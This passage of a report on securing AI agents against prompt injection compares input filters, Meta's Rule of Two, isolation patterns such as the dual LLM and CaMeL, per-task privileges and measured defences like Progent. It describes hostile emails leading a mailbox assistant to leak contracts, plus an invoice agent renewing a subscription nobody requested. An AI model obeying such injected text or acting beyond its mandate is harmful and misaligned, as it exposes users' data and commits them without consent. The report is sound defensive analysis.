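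Zenity Labs' *Breaking down AgentKit's Guardrails*, a review of the guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, comes closer than the other sources to alleging false assurance. It concludes that the guardrails "give the impression of security" but are much weaker than they appear, and it recommends enforceable limits on what an agent can do. The reviewers tested the guardrails on a few examples and did not ask developers how safe they felt, so the review is evidence about the software's weaknesses, not about developers' beliefs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives similar advice to companies that use its products. It says that a model can review actions and recommend escalation, but that such advisory checks should "never be the only protection" against effects that must not happen automatically.

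These writers mostly blame convenience for agents having too much access. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction" and never reviews its permissions again. Lakera says that browsing agents come with broad permissions for the same reason. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, calls the danger "the architectural cost of usefulness", because people want agents that can read their data, understand outside material and act on it. This doesn't rule out risk compensation, but people who work on agent security evidently don't need it to explain why agents have too much access.

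Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) suggests another way filters could increase risk. It says, without giving figures, that many AI pilot projects never reach production because companies lack confidence in their security. If a filter gives a company that confidence, the company may launch an assistant it would otherwise have shelved, which increases the possible damage even if the assistant's privileges stay as planned. McKerchar, who also gives no figures, has a different impression, that pilots fail when companies restrict agents so heavily that they become useless.

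Nobody has compared the privileges developers grant after reading a vendor's slogan with those they grant after reading the NCSC's warnings. The missing experiment on developers could include this comparison by giving some participants the slogan and others the warnings.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can avoid the question of how far to trust a filter by setting privileges as if it were absent. One rule of this kind comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta makes the Prompt Guard filters but gives them no credit in the rule. Until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

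- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions, or there must be another reliable check. The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" but covers more, because the third property includes actions such as deleting a file. The wide mailbox assistant has all three properties. The table adapts Meta's email example to show three ways to fix this.

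| Property removed | Change to the wide assistant | What employees lose | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads mail and files only from trusted people, and fetches no web pages | Help with mail from strangers | Nothing, unless a trusted person passes it on |
| Private data | Works in a test mailbox without company files | Nearly everything | Make the assistant send messages that contain nothing private |
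| Changes and outside communication | Sends mail only to trusted recipients or after approval, changes no files, and opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources | Unattended replies to strangers | Mislead the employee or tamper with a draft |

Removing access to private data makes little sense for an agent that reads a mailbox, but Meta recommends it for a web research agent, which can use a browser that isn't logged in to anything. Removing untrustworthy input requires knowing whom to trust, and checking the sender may not be enough, because a trusted colleague can forward an email that a supplier wrote.

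The third option resembles the narrow assistant but can still read all company files. It works only if the developer finds every way data can leave. Microsoft's Copilot could not send mail, but it leaked data through an image URL.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The mailbox assistant could look up a delivery schedule on a supplier's website, give up web access and sending for the rest of the session, and then open the contract and answer on screen. The switch must not be reversed during the session because hostile text from the website may still be in the prompt. If the assistant could send mail again, that text could make it forward the contract.

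For a programming agent that must change live systems without constant approval, Meta proposes filtering everything the agent reads by author. This is also an input filter, but it doesn't try to recognise attacks. Rewording a hostile message therefore doesn't help a stranger get past it, unless they can fake or borrow a trusted identity.

The rule doesn't limit how much private data an agent can reach. An assistant that reads one mailbox and one that reads every file in the company can both satisfy it. For this reason, Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

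### Separating hostile text from powerful tools

David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, once the mailbox assistant opened a supplier's email, it could still write to the company's staff, as the supplier could, but it could not search the contracts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects such rules to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads unreliable data loses the right to alter anything more reliable.

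An assistant that loses its tools whenever it opens an email can't do much with the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that preserve more of the assistant's usefulness, and they consider three of them suitable for an email and calendar assistant. All six share the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in.

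The first is called plan-then-execute. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find out whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date and to tell Maria in the warehouse. Before opening any mail, the model plans two steps, searching for the supplier's emails and writing to Maria. The harness then permits only those steps. A hostile email can't add a search of the contracts or change the recipient, but it can change what the assistant tells Maria.

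The second pattern, the dual LLM, gives tools to one model and has a second model, without tools, read the emails. The second model extracts the delivery date, and ordinary software stores it under a label. The first model then instructs the software to insert the labelled value into a message to Maria. Because the first model never receives the emails or the date, instructions hidden in an email can't reach it. But if the date is three weeks late, the first model can't respond by contacting another supplier unless the designer lets the second model return a restricted answer such as "late" or "on time".

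The third, code-then-execute, takes this further by having the model write a short program for the whole task. The program can call tools and use models without tools to process text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a system of this kind called CaMeL runs the program in a special interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules at each step. The mailbox assistant could therefore have a rule that text from a contract may go only to people entitled to read it, whatever instructions an email contains.

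The other three patterns suit more limited jobs:

- In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools examines each file and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can get itself wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect how the assistant treats other files.
- An action selector translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. The mailbox assistant could archive messages this way, but not summarise them.
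- Context minimization deletes the user's request once the system has turned it into something like a database query. This helps if an employee unknowingly pastes in hostile text.

All six leave the developer free to add a filter, but none depends on it catching anything.

### Privileges for one task at a time

While the patterns restrict what hostile text can make an agent do, developers can also use per-task least privilege to restrict what the agent can reach. OpenAI recommends tying an agent's authority to its current task, issuing short-lived credentials for the resources it needs, and cancelling them when the task ends.

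To answer the question about the delivery date, the mailbox assistant would get permission to search one employee's mail for messages from that supplier. For a holiday notice, it could send one message to a list of regular contacts but open no files. It could still use every tool the wide version has, but never all at once. A hostile email it read while looking for the delivery date could not make it search the contracts or send anything.

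This approach can also prevent harm that involves no attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract. An injection filter would not catch this, because no one has sent hostile text.

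Someone still has to decide which permissions each task requires. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. Each quality was present in about half of the systems, but no system fully achieved all three. The commercial agents they examined often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer users could hardly inspect or control.

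Recurring jobs are another difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If its permissions expire after each run, someone has to renew them daily, but letting them persist gives the agent standing access again.

### What the restrictions cost

Narisetty and colleagues measured the downsides of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. They ran a small open model on three sets of tasks, with and without Progent, using a standard set of attacks. The table shows the averages of three runs.

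| Tasks | Successful attacks, without Progent | Successful attacks, with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without Progent | Tasks completed under attack, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work, including mail and calendars | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

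In the banking tasks, Progent stopped nine in ten attacks without reducing the work completed. In the office tasks, which most resemble the mailbox assistant's, it halved the work completed. It prevented no attacks there, because the model ignored the hostile instructions even without Progent. A stronger model might have behaved differently. With Progent, each task also took about 15 times as many model calls, mostly to write and update Progent's rules.

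The average reduction in successful attacks gives a break-even factor of about 6. When the team adapted its attack to Progent, the success rate fell to 2.6%. This is encouraging because adaptive attacks have beaten many filters. However, the team tried only one kind of adapted attack and suspects that the changes also made it less persuasive to the agent. Attackers who can revise their approach many times might do better. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

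Other restrictions reduce task completion less. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it, while using nearly three times as many tokens. None of the injection attacks its designers considered succeeded. But McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. Red Hat says that a related design, in which a model without privileges turns risky text into fixed fields such as dates and names, has to be built separately for each application. Developers may therefore choose a filter because it is the protection they can install today.

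Restrictions also need upkeep. If an agent may contact only addresses on an approved list, each new service has to be added to it, and McKerchar warns that this becomes a real burden across many agents. OpenAI also says controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight.

Approval prompts, like filters, can give developers false assurance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people may click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". A developer who trusts the employee to check every message might open all company files to the assistant, just as another developer might after installing a filter. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and saving people's attention for rare, irreversible ones.

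### Attacks that the restrictions still allow

Even a system that enforces its rules perfectly can have the wrong rules or apply them to the wrong data. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most structural defences treat whatever the user types as trusted, so an employee who pastes in a stranger's text gives that text the employee's authority. One system also treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a missing label could have the same effect as an attack that a filter misses.

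Some useful tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. When an employee says, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar," the email has to influence what the agent does. The usual answer is to ask the employee to approve the entry, which brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

Limiting an assistant's actions also doesn't prevent a hostile email from producing a misleading summary. If the summary convinces an employee that a supplier's bank details have changed, the employee may make the fraudulent payment without the assistant using any tool. The CaMeL paper also shows that information can leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. Structural limits are still useful, but treating them as complete protection is the same mistake as overrating a filter.

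### The case for counting a measured filter

If a filter reduces successful attacks under realistic conditions, a developer who sets privileges as if it were absent may forbid useful work that the company could do at an acceptable risk. Engineers often rely on imperfect protections after measuring how well they work, and on this view developers can do the same with filters.

The strict rules are also inconsistent, because they count human approval as a protection but ignore software, even though both are imperfect. Meta, for example, lets an agent have all three risky properties if a person approves its actions. Yet auto mode's classifier blocked many more clearly dangerous commands than the paid testers of Claude Code did, so counting only human approval isn't always the cautious choice. However, that classifier checks actions, and most input filters have done much worse against determined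 attackers.

Much of the official advice is compatible with this view. The six agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, widening access and autonomy as evaluations justify it and narrowing them after failures. OpenAI says companies can consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work. It means limits on access, which are easier to verify than a filter, but the same reasoning would apply to a filter with equally good evidence. The Frontier Model Forum warns against relying on detection alone, but it also doubts that fixed limits alone can properly balance security and usefulness.

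Meta's rule applies only until detection becomes reliable, and Meta hopes automated overseers can eventually give the approvals it now asks of people. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much evidence a developer needs before widening privileges than about whether a filter could ever justify doing so.

### What a developer would have to measure

The developer needs to know how often attacks succeed against the deployed assistant, with its own model, filter threshold and kinds of mail, when attackers can revise their messages as often as they could in practice. A vendor's block rate on a fixed test set is not enough to show this.

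The test should also cover the version the developer plans to launch, because new tools and data give attackers new opportunities. Suppose that 40 of 100 independent attack scenarios succeed against the narrow assistant without a filter, and five of 100 succeed against the wide assistant with one. If both face the same number of attacks, these results suggest that the possible damage from a successful attack can grow up to eightfold before the company is worse off than it was without a filter. But with only 100 scenarios, the true success rate against the wide version could plausibly be about 11%, which would reduce the safe multiple to about 3.5 even if the 40% is exact.

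This result could justify tripling the possible damage, for example by letting the assistant search one department's files. It would not justify opening every file in the company if that multiplied the damage by 30. The filter would also have protected the assistant with narrower access, so even the smaller expansion gives up some safety for usefulness.

Stronger claims need many more tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks of the tested kinds succeed, a developer needs about 300 independent scenarios with no successful attacks. Many small teams lack the resources to develop that many realistic attacks, though they could share the work or hire specialists. A developer who can't get such evidence has little basis for granting wider access because of a filter.

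The average loss can also be low even when one possible loss would be too large for the company to survive. A developer might take the filter into account when deciding whether the assistant can file messages or propose meetings without approval, since people can undo those actions. OpenAI's advice implies that sending contracts outside the company requires a firm limit in addition to the filter, such as a fixed list of recipients or a person's approval.

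The evidence also becomes outdated as models, attacks and tools change. The developer should therefore repeat the test after every major change and decide in advance what result would lead to narrower access. For example, if attacks succeed twice as often in the next test, the developer would have to halve the possible damage to keep the expected loss the same.
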